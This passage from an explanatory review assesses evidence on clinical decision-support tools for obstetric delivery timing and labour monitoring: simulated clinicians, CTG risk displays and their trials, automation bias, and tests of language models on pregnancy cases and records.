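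But a simulator can match outcomes under existing practice and still be wrong about a new rule. The flawed preeclampsia simulator predicts 8 complications when 80 women deliver and 20 wait, which matches the hospital's records exactly. Its error appears only when those choices change. A better test would be to simulate both policies from a randomised trial and check whether the difference in outcomes matches the trial's. For preeclampsia after 34 weeks, the pooled trials could serve as this test for both mothers and newborns, as long as the simulator's builders had not already used the trial results.

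### Artificial clinicians

A delivery tool would only advise, so its effect would also depend on how doctors responded. *SimClinician* (Cenacchi, Cao and Richards, 2025) simulates how clinicians respond to AI advice. It presents an AI's estimates of depression and post-traumatic stress to artificial psychologists, who can accept the estimate, move it up or down, or defer the decision. The study used 276 recorded interviews to generate 480,000 simulated decisions, 10,000 for each of 48 combinations of screen design, time limit and decision-making style.

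Cenacchi and colleagues' main result was that asking for one extra click before an override raised acceptance of the AI's estimate by 22.9 percentage points. They attribute this to people's known tendency to stay with a default option, but their published algorithm largely builds the result in. It gives each possible action a probability and picks one at random. If it picks an override whose probability is below a set threshold, it changes the decision to acceptance.

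Suppose, with invented figures, that an artificial psychologist has a 60% chance of accepting an estimate, a 25% chance of raising it and a 15% chance of lowering it. Because 15% is below a threshold of 20%, the threshold turns every decision to lower the estimate into an acceptance, and acceptance rises to 75%. The threshold can never reduce acceptance, however many decisions the researchers simulate.

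Higher acceptance also may not be an improvement, because the artificial psychologists have no information about whether the AI is right. An extra click that discouraged doctors from overriding a delivery tool would help when the tool's advice was good but cause harm when it was bad. The extra click could strengthen automation bias, the tendency to follow a machine's output even when other evidence shows it is wrong.

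Cenacchi and colleagues also report that 95% of decisions took less than about 139 milliseconds and conclude that the extra click takes little effort. No clinician could read the screen in that time, so the figure measures the software's speed. They say their artificial clinicians are deliberately simple and warn against mistaking gains in the simulation for clinical benefit. They plan to adjust the system using small pilot studies. Learning how often an extra click stops a doctor from correcting a mistake would require experiments with real clinicians.

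### Faults that artificial patients can reveal

Testing a tool on simulated patients is still worthwhile before clinicians use it on a ward, because some faults will show up even if the simulation only roughly matches the real disease.

| Possible fault | Test | Result that should stop the project |
|---|---|---|
| Coding error | Change one input and see which way the advice moves | Giving the mother more weight makes the tool favour the baby |
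| Unsafe advice | Simulate women with findings that require delivery in any week | The tool advises waiting after a seizure |
| Dependence on an assumption | Vary each uncertain risk across its plausible range | A slightly higher stillbirth risk reverses the advice |
| Needless complexity | Compare the learned rule with a simple one | It does no better than "deliver at 37 weeks, or earlier if a danger sign appears" |

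The first test would have revealed the reversed weights in Sinkey and colleagues' formula. An automated check of the screen can find other coding errors. For example, SimClinician includes a program that presses the buttons on the real dashboard, which could reveal an "override" button that wrongly records an acceptance.

The test for unsafe advice matters because a rule with a good average score can still make dangerous recommendations. In Rhee's study, about 6% of the learned rule's choices violated clinical guidelines, and a separate filter blocked them. A delivery tool could have a similar filter for findings that require delivery at any stage of pregnancy. Testers can use simulated patients to show that the filter works for every combination they think of, but not for a complication they forgot to include.

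Varying the assumptions shows developers where they need better data, although it cannot show which assumptions are correct. If the advice for women at 35 weeks changes whenever the assumed benefit of steroids changes, a study of steroids would improve the tool more than simulating another million women.

The Nigerian messaging study shows why the comparison with a simple rule belongs on the list. After training on about 10,000 simulated mothers, Q-learning arrived at the same policy as a one-sentence rule: send an ordinary message when WhatsApp allows it and a pre-approved template when it does not. The two effectively tied in all 13 tests with altered assumptions. When a learned rule for delivery timing only matches a simple one, the simple one is better for clinicians because they can read it and see when it does not fit a patient.

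## Risk displays in labour and how clinicians use them

Once labour has started, clinicians have minutes or hours to decide whether to let it continue or speed up the birth. Much of their information about the baby comes from a cardiotocograph, a continuous tracing of the baby's heart rate and the mother's contractions. Clinicians often interpret the same tracing differently, so developers have built software to help. Researchers have tested the software's displays with practising midwives and doctors, mostly on staged or replayed cases and occasionally during real births.

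### Fit4Labour: two patients' details, one patient's risk

*Multicenter Usability Evaluation and Co-Development of a Digital Decision-Support Tool* (Tome, Laurent and colleagues, 2026) describes Fit4Labour, a research tool from the University of Oxford for the first assessment in labour. In this assessment, staff decide how closely to monitor the baby, where the birth should take place and whether it is urgent. The clinician enters risk factors such as the mother's age, diabetes, and meconium (the baby's first stool) in the waters. The software analyses the tracing and combines the results with these factors, using a model developed from more than 147,000 tracings linked to birth outcomes.

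The screen shows the baby's risk as green, amber or red, with a numerical score. It also shows how the risk has changed during the recording, and heart rate details such as variability, accelerations and decelerations. The tool produces reports after 20 and 60 minutes.

The score estimates the risk of severe compromise, which means stillbirth during labour, death within 28 days, seizures or encephalopathy (disturbed brain function, often from lack of oxygen). All of these are grave, so this composite outcome is easier to interpret than those that include low blood sugar or a short stay in a neonatal unit. The tool uses the mother's details as inputs but doesn't estimate harm to her. A red score may lead to an emergency caesarean, and the clinician has to weigh the risks of that operation without help from the screen. The fullPIERS calculator, by contrast, estimates only the mother's risk.

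In a retrospective analysis, the algorithm used the first 20 minutes of the tracing to identify about one in three of the babies who later showed severe compromise. Staff did not recognise many of these babies' problems until 8 to 10 hours later. Earlier warning could help, but the analysis cannot show that earlier delivery would have prevented the harm.

The algorithm also missed about two in three severely compromised babies. If 3 in every 1,000 babies were severely compromised, it would identify one and miss two, so the babies it did not flag would still have a risk of about 2 per 1,000. A green score would be reassuring mainly because severe compromise is rare, and only slightly because of the algorithm's assessment.

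### What 26 clinicians wanted changed

Between December 2022 and May 2025, 15 midwives and 11 doctors at three English hospitals took part in the user study. Twelve of them, in Oxford, tried successive versions of the tool and suggested improvements. The other 14, in Birmingham and Buckinghamshire, evaluated the finished version. Participants watched a five-minute video that explained the tool's purpose but deliberately not how to operate it. They then had up to five minutes for each of four staged cases, in which they entered risk factors, generated reports, took notes and updated the patient's details. Afterwards, they rated the tool and discussed it in interviews or focus groups.

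The finished version scored 85.8 out of 100 on a standard usability questionnaire, where a score above 80 counts as excellent. The four midwives in Birmingham gave it an average of 76.3. Tome and colleagues attribute the lower score to the midwives' experience with existing systems and argue that it strengthens the findings. The score could equally mean that the tool suited their work less well, and four people are too few to tell which explanation is right.

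These scores show that clinicians could operate the tool. Nobody had to decide whether to deliver a baby, so the study did not test whether the tool improves decisions. Members of the development team ran the sessions, and a planned company may sell the tool.

The clinicians' most serious complaint was that the tool left out risk factors. It had no place to enter reduced fetal movements, a baby small for its gestational age, a previous stillbirth, or bleeding before labour. A woman whose last baby was stillborn could therefore get the same green score as a woman without that history. One doctor warned that the output could seem "very accurate and specific" while omitting something important.

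Clinicians also wanted to see how much each factor contributed to the score. Some thought an hour was too long to wait for a report in a busy assessment unit. Others asked for structured training and links to existing hospital systems, and pointed out that an English-only tool would be hard to use when explaining risks through an interpreter.

Participants disagreed about what would happen if women saw the score. Some expected more requests for caesareans, while staff in Buckinghamshire thought accurate figures would reduce requests by correcting the belief that a caesarean is always safer. Several participants worried about relying on the tool too much, and one said, "it can deskill people". But midwives thought a score would help when they phoned a senior colleague, because it would give them something firmer to report than being unhappy with a tracing.

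### Reading 100 tracings with and without help

A larger experiment tested whether computer help makes clinicians' judgements more accurate. Ben M’Barek, Ben M’Barek and colleagues (2026), in *Randomised study of human machine collaboration for cardiotocography interpretation during labour*, recruited 211 midwives, obstetricians and trainee doctors from 23 countries. On a website, participants viewed up to 100 recordings of the last 45 minutes before past births and predicted whether the pH of the blood in the baby's umbilical artery would be below 7.15. A low pH means the blood is too acidic, a sign that the baby may have been short of oxygen.

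The website showed each participant a random two thirds of the recordings with an analysis by DeepCTG, a fairly simple statistical model. DeepCTG uses the highest and lowest baseline heart rate and the total areas of the accelerations and decelerations. The analysis marked these features on the tracing and gave a probability of low pH, a risk category (low, moderate or high) and the contribution of each feature to the estimate. It did not include advice about delivery.

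The clinicians made 8,219 predictions, 5,556 of them with help. They were right 54.0% of the time without help and 61.4% with it. With help, they also identified 61.7% of the babies with a low pH, up from 49.3%. The share of normal babies they correctly identified rose from 58.7% to 61.2%, but chance could explain that difference.

Half of the recordings came from babies with a low pH, so guessing would have been right half the time. Clinicians working alone did only slightly better, which shows how little they can learn about the baby's pH from 45 minutes of tracing. They may do better on a labour ward, where they can examine the woman and follow the tracing for hours.

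Low pH is also much less common in ordinary practice. In a large trial described in *Computerised interpretation of fetal heart rate during labour (INFANT)*, Brocklehurst, Field and colleagues (2017) found a pH below 7.15 in about 11.5% of the babies who had a measurement. If clinicians were as accurate on such a ward as in the experiment, the results per 1,000 births would be:

| Per 1,000 births | Without help | With help |
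|---|---|---|
| Babies with low pH, correctly identified | 57 | 71 |
| Babies with low pH, missed | 58 | 44 |
| False alarms | 366 | 343 |

Computer help would identify 14 more babies with a low pH, but about five in six alarms would still be false. If clinicians performed a caesarean after every alarm, many mothers would have an operation that did not help their babies. Most babies with a pH just under 7.15 do well, so even a correct alarm would not always justify intervening.

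The experiment also differed from labour in other respects. It excluded caesarean births, which removed many cases where staff had been worried enough to operate. Participants knew the baby's birth weight, which clinicians can only estimate before delivery. DeepCTG's developers had already validated it on the database that supplied the recordings, so it may be less accurate elsewhere.

### When the computer was wrong

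Automation bias, or following a machine when it is wrong, is a concern for any risk display, and rules on human oversight address it. To measure it, researchers need to know how often clinicians make the same mistake without the machine.

Ben M’Barek and colleagues' results allow a rough estimate. With help, clinicians disagreed with the computer in 31.6% of readings, and the computer was right in 66.6% of those disagreements. (The article attaches this 31.6% to unaided readings and 41.0% to aided ones, but only the reverse fits its overall figure of 34.6%.) The possible outcomes with help were therefore:

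- Only the computer was right: 0.316 × 66.6% = 21.0%
- Only the clinician was right: 31.6% − 21.0% = 10.6%
- Both were right: 61.4% − 10.6% = 50.8%
- Both were wrong: the remaining 17.6%

The computer was wrong in 28.2% of these readings (10.6% + 17.6%), and clinicians were right in about 38% of those (10.6 ÷ 28.2). Completing the comparison requires the same calculation for the unaided readings.

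| Clinicians' accuracy | Without help | With help |
|---|---|---|
| When the computer was right | 59% | 71% |
| When the computer was wrong | 42% | 38% |

When the computer's advice was wrong, clinicians gave the wrong answer in 62% of cases, but they would have been wrong in 58% of those cases without the advice. Most of the tracings that the computer misread were also hard for people to read. The 4-percentage-point difference suggests some automation bias, but it is small enough that chance might explain it.

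In this experiment, clinicians disagreed with the computer's correct estimates more often than they accepted its incorrect ones. The computer alone would have been correct about 72% of the time, compared with 61% for clinicians who could see its estimate.

That would not justify letting the computer decide on a labour ward, where a clinician may disagree for good reasons that the model cannot take into account. Participants also learned after every case whether their prediction was right, which helped them judge how far to trust the computer. Staff on a ward rarely get such clear feedback. If they deliver a baby quickly and its pH is normal, they cannot tell whether the alarm was false or whether their action prevented harm.

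### Junior and senior clinicians

Computer help improved the accuracy of clinicians with up to five years' experience and of those with more. Ben M'Barek and colleagues report that the less experienced clinicians improved most, coming close to the level of their experienced colleagues.

The paper also reports that clinicians' success rates varied less with help, with the standard deviation falling from 12.0 to 8.2 percentage points. This is weaker evidence than it seems, because each participant read about twice as many tracings with help as without it, and a success rate calculated from more readings varies less by chance. If chance caused all of the original variation, the extra readings alone would have reduced the standard deviation to about 8.3.

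Experience may affect both how clinicians use a display and how much they gain from it. *Augmenting Clinical Decision-Making with an Interactive and Interpretable AI Copilot* (2026) describes a study in which kidney specialists and obstetric clinicians used a tool called AICare. Juniors tended to use it to organise their analysis, while seniors spent extra time checking and criticising it. The researchers say that AICare reduced mental workload particularly for juniors, but the average reduction was about 6 points out of 100 in both groups. The study had only seven juniors and nine seniors, too few to reliably detect a difference between the groups.

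A display designed for both junior and senior clinicians could show the main risks first and let users open the underlying measurements. But the juniors who most need help may be the least able to recognise a wrong estimate. In a trauma experiment, one surgical resident said they might be "more afraid to go against what the AI says" in a real emergency.

### Information or a recommendation

The experiment in *To Recommend or Not to Recommend* (Mastrianni, Kim and colleagues, 2025) compared two kinds of help. Thirty-five doctors and other trauma clinicians worked through 12 staged cases adapted from the records of injured children. For each child, they decided whether to give a blood transfusion and whether brain surgery or a similar procedure was necessary. They listened to a recorded description of the case for about 90 seconds, then had 30 more seconds to finish.

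Each participant worked under three conditions:

- **No support (three cases):** only the recorded report and a monitor showing vital signs.
- **Information (three cases):** a display that also collected the findings as they came in and highlighted abnormal ones.
- **Information and recommendations (six cases):** the same display, with a risk prediction and a recommendation for each treatment at the end of the report.

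The researchers simulated the AI so they could control its mistakes. They assigned each participant 12 recommendations, of which nine (75%) were right. Participants knew the system could make mistakes but not how often.

The type of support was associated with accuracy (p = 0.01). The researchers then compared the conditions in pairs using odds ratios, where a ratio above 1 means the first condition had higher odds of a correct decision.

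| Comparison | Odds ratio (95% interval) | p-value |
|---|---|---|
| Information vs no support | 1.26 (0.79 to 1.98) | 0.33 |
| Information and recommendation vs no support | 1.80 (1.21 to 2.70) | 0.01 |
| Information and recommendation vs information alone | 1.44 (0.96 to 2.14) | 0.15 |

Information combined with a recommendation was better than no support. The last row does not show that the recommendation made the difference, and the experiment had no condition with a recommendation alone.

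The timing of the answers also suggests that some of the apparent benefit of recommendations may be due to chance. Until the recorded report ended, the two displays showed the same information and neither showed a recommendation. Yet final answers chosen during the report were right 64% of the time in the recommendation condition and 55% in the information condition. A few participants changed their answers after seeing a recommendation, which affects the comparison, but too few did so to explain most of the gap.

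Participants rarely changed their minds once a recommendation appeared. In the 203 decisions where they saw a correct recommendation, they switched from a wrong answer to the right one 15 times and kept a wrong answer 51 times. In the 71 decisions where they saw an incorrect recommendation, they switched from the right answer to a wrong one only twice. In another 134 decisions, they moved on to the next case before the recommendation appeared.

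Mastrianni and colleagues found that whether a recommendation was correct had no significant effect (p = 0.47). But that analysis included the decisions participants made before they saw the recommendation, so it mainly shows that late advice has little influence, whether right or wrong. It does not show that clinicians can safely ignore bad advice.

### Advice before or after judgement

A designer can reduce automation bias by asking clinicians for a provisional decision before showing them the advice. Mastrianni and colleagues review earlier experiments in which people who decided first were less likely to accept the advice, whether or not it was correct, and found the system less useful. Deciding first therefore prevents some errors but causes others. In the tracing experiment, where clinicians already rejected too many correct estimates, it might have lowered their accuracy.

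Under time pressure, it matters more whether people see advice before or after making their own decision. Rastogi and colleagues, whose work the review describes, showed people a prediction at the start of a task. Those with less time were less likely to move far enough away from a wrong prediction. Cao and colleagues gave advice after people had made an initial decision, and those with less time were more likely to keep their own answer. In both experiments, hurried people tended to stick with the first answer, whether it was the prediction or their own. Swaroop and colleagues found that showing advice first under time pressure led to faster answers with similar accuracy. None of the participants in these three experiments were experts in the tasks.

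For preeclampsia at 35 weeks, the team usually has hours to decide. A screen could first show the separate risks of delivering and waiting, then prompt the clinician to record a provisional plan, and only then show any recommendation. If the recommendation differed from the plan, the clinician could reconsider or explain why it did not fit the patient. During labour, a baby's heart rate may fall so suddenly that even a short delay is dangerous. An immediate alert makes more sense then, even if it increases automation bias.

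The trauma experiment supports testing such a design, but its results may not apply to delivery timing. Participants worked alone online, whereas a delivery decision usually involves a midwife, one or more doctors and the woman herself. They also had less than two and a half minutes per case and treated only one patient at a time.

The trauma cases also had answers that the researchers could treat as correct. Two doctors had agreed on whether each child with possible severe bleeding needed blood, and hospital records showed whether each child had received a brain procedure. The choice between delivering and waiting at 35 weeks often has no such correct answer, because two women with the same risks may reasonably choose differently. Any recommendation depends on a maternal weight α, so a developer could not call it "75% correct" without first deciding whose values to use.

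Showing only information does not completely remove this problem. Many participants saw the information display as objective, but one pointed out that it could emphasise the wrong finding or omit something important. Mastrianni and colleagues suggest listing information that is still missing. A deliver-or-wait screen should also list missing risks, for example by showing "no estimate of harm to the mother" beside a prediction for the baby.

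### INFANT: computer alerts during real births

Researchers tested computer interpretation of tracings in real labours long before these experiments. The INFANT trial, which ran from 2010 to 2013, randomly assigned 47,062 women at 24 maternity units in the United Kingdom and Ireland to monitoring with or without decision-support software. The software issued blue, yellow or red alerts, in increasing order of severity, but did not recommend any action.

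In the software group, 172 babies (0.7%) had a poor outcome, meaning death or significant illness linked to signs of compromise at birth, compared with 171 (0.7%) in the other group. The adjusted risk ratio was 1.01 (0.82 to 1.25), so a reduction of more than about a fifth is unlikely. Development was also similar among the children followed to age two.

The software affected care slightly. Staff took blood samples from the baby's scalp to check for acidity in 10.3% of labours with the software and 9.5% without it. Yellow alerts were also less frequent in the software group, perhaps because staff responded to early warnings, for example by giving less of a drug that strengthens contractions. Brocklehurst and colleagues had no direct evidence for this explanation.

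False alarms were common. An expert reviewed the last red alert in each of 473 readable tracings and judged that only 58% of these alerts reflected a real concern about the baby. In another 27%, the monitor had picked up the mother's heartbeat instead of the baby's.

An expert panel reviewed the cases of 71 babies in the trial who had a poor outcome and acidic blood, and judged that better care might have changed the outcome for 27 of them (14 in the software group and 13 in the other). The trial's most useful finding may be that most of the preventable failures seemed to involve poor decisions after staff had recognised the abnormal tracing. Software that only helps staff recognise abnormal tracings would not have prevented those failures.

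*Generational Leaps in Intrapartum Fetal Surveillance* questions the trial's design because the same staff cared for women in both groups. Using the software might have improved how staff read tracings without it, and they may also have been more careful because they knew they were in a trial. Either effect could hide a benefit. Brocklehurst and colleagues anticipated the first problem but argued that people with poor pattern recognition would still need the software. Learning would have had to carry over almost completely to the group without the software to turn a large benefit into a risk ratio of 1.01.

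INFANT shows why better predictions in Ben M'Barek and colleagues' experiment are weak evidence of healthier babies. The experiment tested only whether clinicians could predict a blood result more accurately. For a display to help, the warning has to come early enough, staff have to believe it and act on it, and the action has to prevent more harm than it causes. INFANT tested older software, so it does not show that Fit4Labour or DeepCTG would fail.

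Fit4Labour might help with the step INFANT identified as weak if a score makes it easier for a midwife to get a senior doctor to come. Its developers plan a clinical evaluation that will measure safety and how quickly staff seek help. A benefit for babies would probably be harder to detect, since even INFANT recorded only 343 poor outcomes among more than 46,000 births.

### ORACLE-AI and other studies under way

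*Artificial Intelligence in Obstetrics*, a 2026 review, finds that most models predicting how a labour will end have been tested only on past records, and that there is little evidence that acting on their predictions improves outcomes. ORACLE-AI, a randomised trial at Hadassah's Mount Scopus hospital in Jerusalem, is intended to test this. The planned enrolment is 400 first-time mothers at 37 weeks or later who are planning a vaginal birth.

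According to the trial's registry entry, as copied by Syfrah (2026), half of the women will have a staff-only dashboard in their electronic record. It shows the probability of an unplanned caesarean as a percentage, with a 95% interval and a graph over time. The estimate uses information from admission, cervical examinations, contractions and notes on the baby's heart tracing, and updates every five to seven minutes. The dashboard gives no alerts or recommendations.

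Clinical Trials Finder's *Obstetric Risk Assessment & Cesarean-delivery in Labor Estimation Using Artificial Intelligence* gives the trial's start date as 19 May 2026. TrialX's page of the same title, the latest copy of the registry record, is dated 27 June and lists the trial as recruiting. The researchers planned to finish collecting the main outcome by 30 December 2026 and complete the trial in April 2027, so there are no results yet.

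The main outcome is the rate of unplanned caesareans. The researchers expect the dashboard to be non-inferior to standard care, meaning that it will not raise this rate by more than a set margin. They also hope that it will help staff identify which women can avoid a caesarean (Hadassah, 2026).

The displayed percentage is hard to use for that purpose. Like the time-to-delivery models for preeclampsia, it predicts what doctors will do, and it does not estimate the risks of a caesarean now or of another two hours of labour. The prediction could also become self-fulfilling if a doctor saw the number rising and decided to operate sooner.

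With 400 women, the trial can only roughly estimate the effect on caesarean rates. If 20% of each group had a caesarean, the 95% confidence interval for the difference would extend about 8 percentage points either way. A lower rate would be an improvement only if the babies did equally well, but serious harm to babies is so rare that a trial of this size could rule out only large increases. The same staff may also care for both groups, as in INFANT.

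A larger study at the University of Pennsylvania is examining how introducing a caesarean risk calculator in hospitals affects caesarean use and maternal illness. Tundra Space's *IC-CS Risk* lists an enrolment of 20,000 and a completion date of September 2027.

Other projects are still working on the signals themselves. *Non‐inferiority analysis of a fetal heart rate artificial intelligence algorithm* (Pardasani, Vitullo and colleagues, 2026) compares an algorithm's labelling of tracings with that of nurses. This tests how the algorithm reads tracings, not its effect on births, and an algorithm that matched the nurses perfectly could still repeat their mistakes. The US health research agency ARPA-H plans to start combining new fetal monitoring signals in June 2027 (Health Data Management, 2026). Its programme will then have to work out how to present several signals as one result that clinicians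 can use.

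## Language models given obstetric cases

The tools described so far present risks as numbers, colours or categories. A large language model, the kind of AI behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, writes its advice in sentences. A doctor can describe a patient in ordinary words, or supply her whole record, and ask whether to deliver. Some researchers have asked specialists to grade this written advice, and others have tested the models with multiple-choice questions.

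### Twenty invented cases

*AI Decision-Making Performance in Maternal–Fetal Medicine* (Friedman, Slouk and colleagues, 2025) compared ChatGPT-4 and Google's Gemini with three specialists in high-risk pregnancy. The doctors and chatbots answered the same 20 cases, giving their advice and a reason for it in no more than three sentences per case. Twenty-two other specialists, who weren't told who had written each answer, rated every answer from 1 to 10 for how strongly they agreed with it. They also judged its accuracy, meaning whether it fitted current guidelines or standard practice.

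ChatGPT-4's accuracy ratings did not differ significantly from the specialists' (p = 0.18), while Gemini's were significantly lower (p < 0.01). Yet Gemini averaged higher for agreement, at 7.0 against 6.6 for ChatGPT-4. The raters considered none of the chatbots' advice unsafe.

The lack of a significant difference between ChatGPT-4 and the specialists does not show that they were equally good, because the study had only 20 cases and the researchers set no margin within which they would call the two equal. Their statistical test also treated 440 ratings as independent, although the same 22 people rated the same 20 answers, so Gemini's lower accuracy is less certain than its p-value suggests. Raters judged 100 answers in about 40 minutes, or 24 seconds each, which is enough time to notice a strange recommendation but hardly enough to check one against a guideline.

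Ratings were more consistent in routine cases, such as well-controlled gestational hypertension, than in complex ones, such as twin–twin transfusion syndrome, in which blood passes unevenly between twins who share a placenta. Friedman and colleagues conclude that in complex cases the models sometimes gave too little priority to trade-offs between mother and fetus, or did not fully cover alternative plans.

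That is plausible, but the ratings are not enough to confirm it. Each rating is a single number for a whole answer, and a three-sentence answer has little room for alternatives. The raters also often differed in how they weighed the mother's risks against the fetus's in these cases, so a low rating might mean that the rater had a different maternal weight α in mind rather than that the model made a mistake.

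The researchers queried the chatbots in November 2024, and both companies have since released much stronger models, so the scores are a poor guide to what a doctor would get today. They also asked each question only once. In *Accuracy and Readability of GPT‐4o Responses to Top Pregnancy FAQs*, Arora, Zayat and Doulaveris (2026) put 50 common questions to GPT-4o twice, using a setting meant to minimise randomness. The two answers differed materially for 37 of the 50. Newer models can vary too. In *Feasibility and Concordance of a Large Language Model (ChatGPT-5)*, a study of 242 gynaecological cancer cases, the advice was fully reproducible in only 37.2% of cases. A doctor who asks about the same patient twice could get different plans, and a test with one answer per case would not show this.

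### Questions built from real records

A larger test, published in September 2026, uses real patients' records. Xiang, Bao and colleagues (2026), in *ObGynLongBench*, created 1,500 multiple-choice questions about 976 pregnancies at one Chinese hospital. They built the questions in four steps:

1. A language model extracted decision rules from textbooks and guidelines. Each rule has branches, so that different findings lead to different actions.
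2. A program searched the records for women to whom a rule might apply, and a language model decided which branch fitted each woman.
3. A language model wrote a question with four options, and the branch determined the correct one. The question states the date of the decision but no diagnosis or test values, which the model under test has to find in the record.
4. Another language model checked that the record supported the answer and chose a cutoff date.

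The program then removed everything recorded after the cutoff. Entries from the same day could still reveal the answer, such as a note that doctors had admitted the woman for induction. The program also deleted that day's diagnoses and any notes or procedures that the checking model had marked as leaks. It could delete earlier notes and prescriptions if they stated the decision, but it kept earlier laboratory results and blood pressures.

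Three junior doctors checked 100 of the questions. By majority vote, they judged 96 of the official answers correct, one wrong and three uncertain. They could see the official answers and did not take the test, so there is no human score for comparison.

### Knowing the evidence and finding it

Each of the 17 models answered every question three times, once with only the key facts, once with all the records from the day of the decision, and once with the full history up to that day. On average, a full history contained 479 laboratory tests, 82 vital-sign measurements and 25 clinical notes. The table shows the percentage of correct answers for five of the models.

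| Model | Key facts supplied | Same-day records | Full history |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 79.1 | 67.1 | 68.7 |
| DeepSeek-V4 Flash | 78.8 | 61.2 | 64.4 |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 77.4 | 62.3 | 64.9 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 75.5 | 58.5 | 59.8 |
| MedGemma 1.5 4B (a medical model) | 64.0 | 48.1 | 41.3 |

Gemini 3 Flash had the best score in all three versions, but its accuracy fell by 10.4 percentage points when it had to find the facts in the full history. The questions were the same, so the drop measures the effect of that search. Accuracy also fell as histories grew longer. The harder topics included hypertensive disorders and cholestasis of pregnancy, a liver condition in which the timing of delivery depends on bile acid levels and gestational age.

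Gemini 3 Flash, the best model, got 31.3% of the questions wrong with the full history and 20.9% wrong with the key facts supplied. About two thirds of its error rate therefore did not come from searching the history, although Xiang and colleagues call the use of evidence a key bottleneck. Some of the errors it made with the key facts supplied may have been defensible choices under a different guideline.

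When three Qwen models could search the record repeatedly, their average accuracy rose from 59.6% to 64.2%, just under a third of the way to the 75.1% they scored when given the facts. Summarising the record in weekly stages lowered accuracy to 57.9%, with the largest drop on questions that depended on older findings. A delivery tool that worked from such a summary might omit a high blood pressure reading from week 12 that would show the woman's hypertension was chronic.

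These scores probably understate what the best models can do, because the commercial models tested were cheaper, faster versions. The researchers used the stronger GPT-5.5 only to help check their grading of other models' reasoning.

### Tests of delivery timing

As of December 2026, nobody appears to have published a test of the strongest current models on when to deliver. Psilopatis, Redling and colleagues (2026), in *The role of large language models in the diagnosis and management*, gave three free chatbots five invented cases, including preeclampsia and fetal growth restriction. Four obstetricians rated the quality of the answers, and DeepSeek scored highest overall. Psilopatis and colleagues conclude only that chatbots can produce "plausible-sounding" responses. Zhao, Zhang and Liu (2026), in *Beyond accuracy*, tested the more recent ChatGPT 5.5, but on care after birth.

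In *Can Chat-GPT read and understand guidelines?* (2024), Psilopatis, Bader and colleagues pasted part of a German guideline on growth restriction into the free version of ChatGPT and asked it when to deliver in five invented cases. Almost all the answers on timing were adequate, but more than half of those on whether birth should be vaginal or caesarean needed rewording or correction.

The timing questions may have been easier because the guideline gives a specific week for many findings. For example, it recommends delivery by 34 weeks if blood stops flowing forward in the umbilical artery between heartbeats. For other findings, it recommends only that doctors consider delivery and weigh the risks of prematurity against those of staying in the womb. ChatGPT's summary repeated the advice about "weighing up the risks" but, like the guideline passage, gave no figures for those risks.

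### What a sentence of advice can leave out

Suppose a doctor asks a language model about a woman at 35 weeks who has preeclampsia without severe features, and gets this reply: "Continue close monitoring and plan delivery at 37 weeks, or sooner if severe features develop. This balances the mother's risk against the risks of prematurity." This invented reply matches usual guidance, and specialists like those in the 20-case study would probably rate it highly.

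The reply does not state the risks of either choice, although the pooled preeclampsia trials provide averages for both mother and baby.

The word "balances" also implies a weighting that the reply doesn't state. Given the trials' break-even weight of about 0.68, the advice to wait makes sense only if one maternal complication counts for less than about two newborn problems. The doctor may agree with that weighting, but the woman might not, and nothing in the reply would prompt anyone to ask her.

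A model's wording can also influence the decision. It could truthfully write, from the same trials, that more than 95% of women who wait avoid a major complication, or that waiting raises the risk by about 70%. *Implicit Framing in Obstetric Counseling Notes* (2026) cites earlier evidence that such framing can affect decisions. The paper uses language models to classify how doctors' notes describe vaginal birth and repeat caesarean after an earlier caesarean. Developers could run a similar check on AI-written advice.

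Finally, the reply gives no probability, so nobody can test its calibration. Asking the model for a number would not solve this. Cristofor, Onicescu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding of Preeclampsia Risk Factors in Large Language Models*, asked eight chatbots for the probability of preeclampsia leading to birth before 37 weeks. They started from a low-risk pregnancy, changed one risk factor at a time, and compared how much each chatbot's estimate moved with how much the Fetal Medicine Foundation's first-trimester model moved.

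GPT-5.2 matched the Foundation's model on whether a factor raised or lowered the risk for 20 of 22 predictors, Claude Opus 4.5 for 18, and Mistral's model for 11, which is what chance would produce. Claude was the closest match overall, but its effect sizes matched only partly (R² = 0.59, where 1 is perfect). The scenarios were invented and had no outcomes, so this was not a test of calibration. Still, a chatbot that gives the wrong weight to high blood pressure is unlikely to give well-calibrated risks for women who have it.

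### A structured answer

A fixed form would make these omissions visible. The example below uses the same invented woman, with averages from the pooled trials.

| Part of the answer | Entry |
|---|---|
| Facts used | 35 weeks and 2 days; blood pressure 148/94 today; platelets 165 today; no headache or visual symptoms |
| Facts missing | No growth scan since 31 weeks; no record of steroids |
| Mother: major complication | Deliver now: 2.6%. Wait: 4.4%. |
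| Baby: any listed problem | Deliver now: 20.9%. Wait: 17.1%. |
| Source and uncertainty | Six trials of women from 34 weeks onward. Relative risk with delivery: mother 0.59 (0.36 to 0.98), baby 1.22 (1.01 to 1.47). These are averages, not estimates for this woman. |
| Advice | Usual guidance is to wait until 37 weeks. The senior author of the 2026 Cochrane review would offer birth now. |
| Weighting | Waiting is better only if one maternal complication counts for less than about two newborn problems |
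| What would change the advice | Deliver if platelets fall, a severe headache persists or the baby shows worrying signs. Reconsider if the woman weighs the risks differently. |

Showing a date beside each fact would help a doctor notice that the model had missed a newer blood result, the kind of error that ObGynLongBench measures. The source matters because guidelines disagree. *Divergent Blood Pressure Thresholds in Hypertensive Disorders of Pregnancy*, a review of 12 guidelines, concludes that the choice of guideline can affect the recommended week of delivery more than the patient's condition does. A fuller form would have separate rows for stillbirth and emergency delivery, which Xu and colleagues list among the risks of waiting.

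A language model could still fill in the form badly. The risks should come from a trial or a tested prediction model, and the language model should only retrieve them. Testers should also check the list of facts the model says it used, because a model can list a fact that had no influence on its advice. They could use Cristofor and colleagues' method of changing one entry at a time. If they lower the platelet count from 165 to 85 and the advice stays the same, the model is not using the count properly.

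The form covers only part of what a woman needs to know. *What should be discussed when considering an induction of labour?* (Bunni, Kingdon and colleagues, 2026) reports two rounds of voting among British parents and professionals, and a meeting that then settled on 12 points for any discussion of induction. The survey covered pain relief, methods and practicalities as well as risks. Most of the parents had university degrees and nobody completed the Arabic or Polish versions, so the list may miss things that matter to other women.

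### Incomplete records and changing patients

In ObGynLongBench, the checking model rejected any case whose record could not support the official answer. This makes the scoring fair, but it also removes many of the patients with missing results whom clinicians see on a hospital ward. A good adviser would sometimes say that the decision has to wait for today's platelet count, and the benchmark cannot show how reliably a model would notice that such a result was missing.

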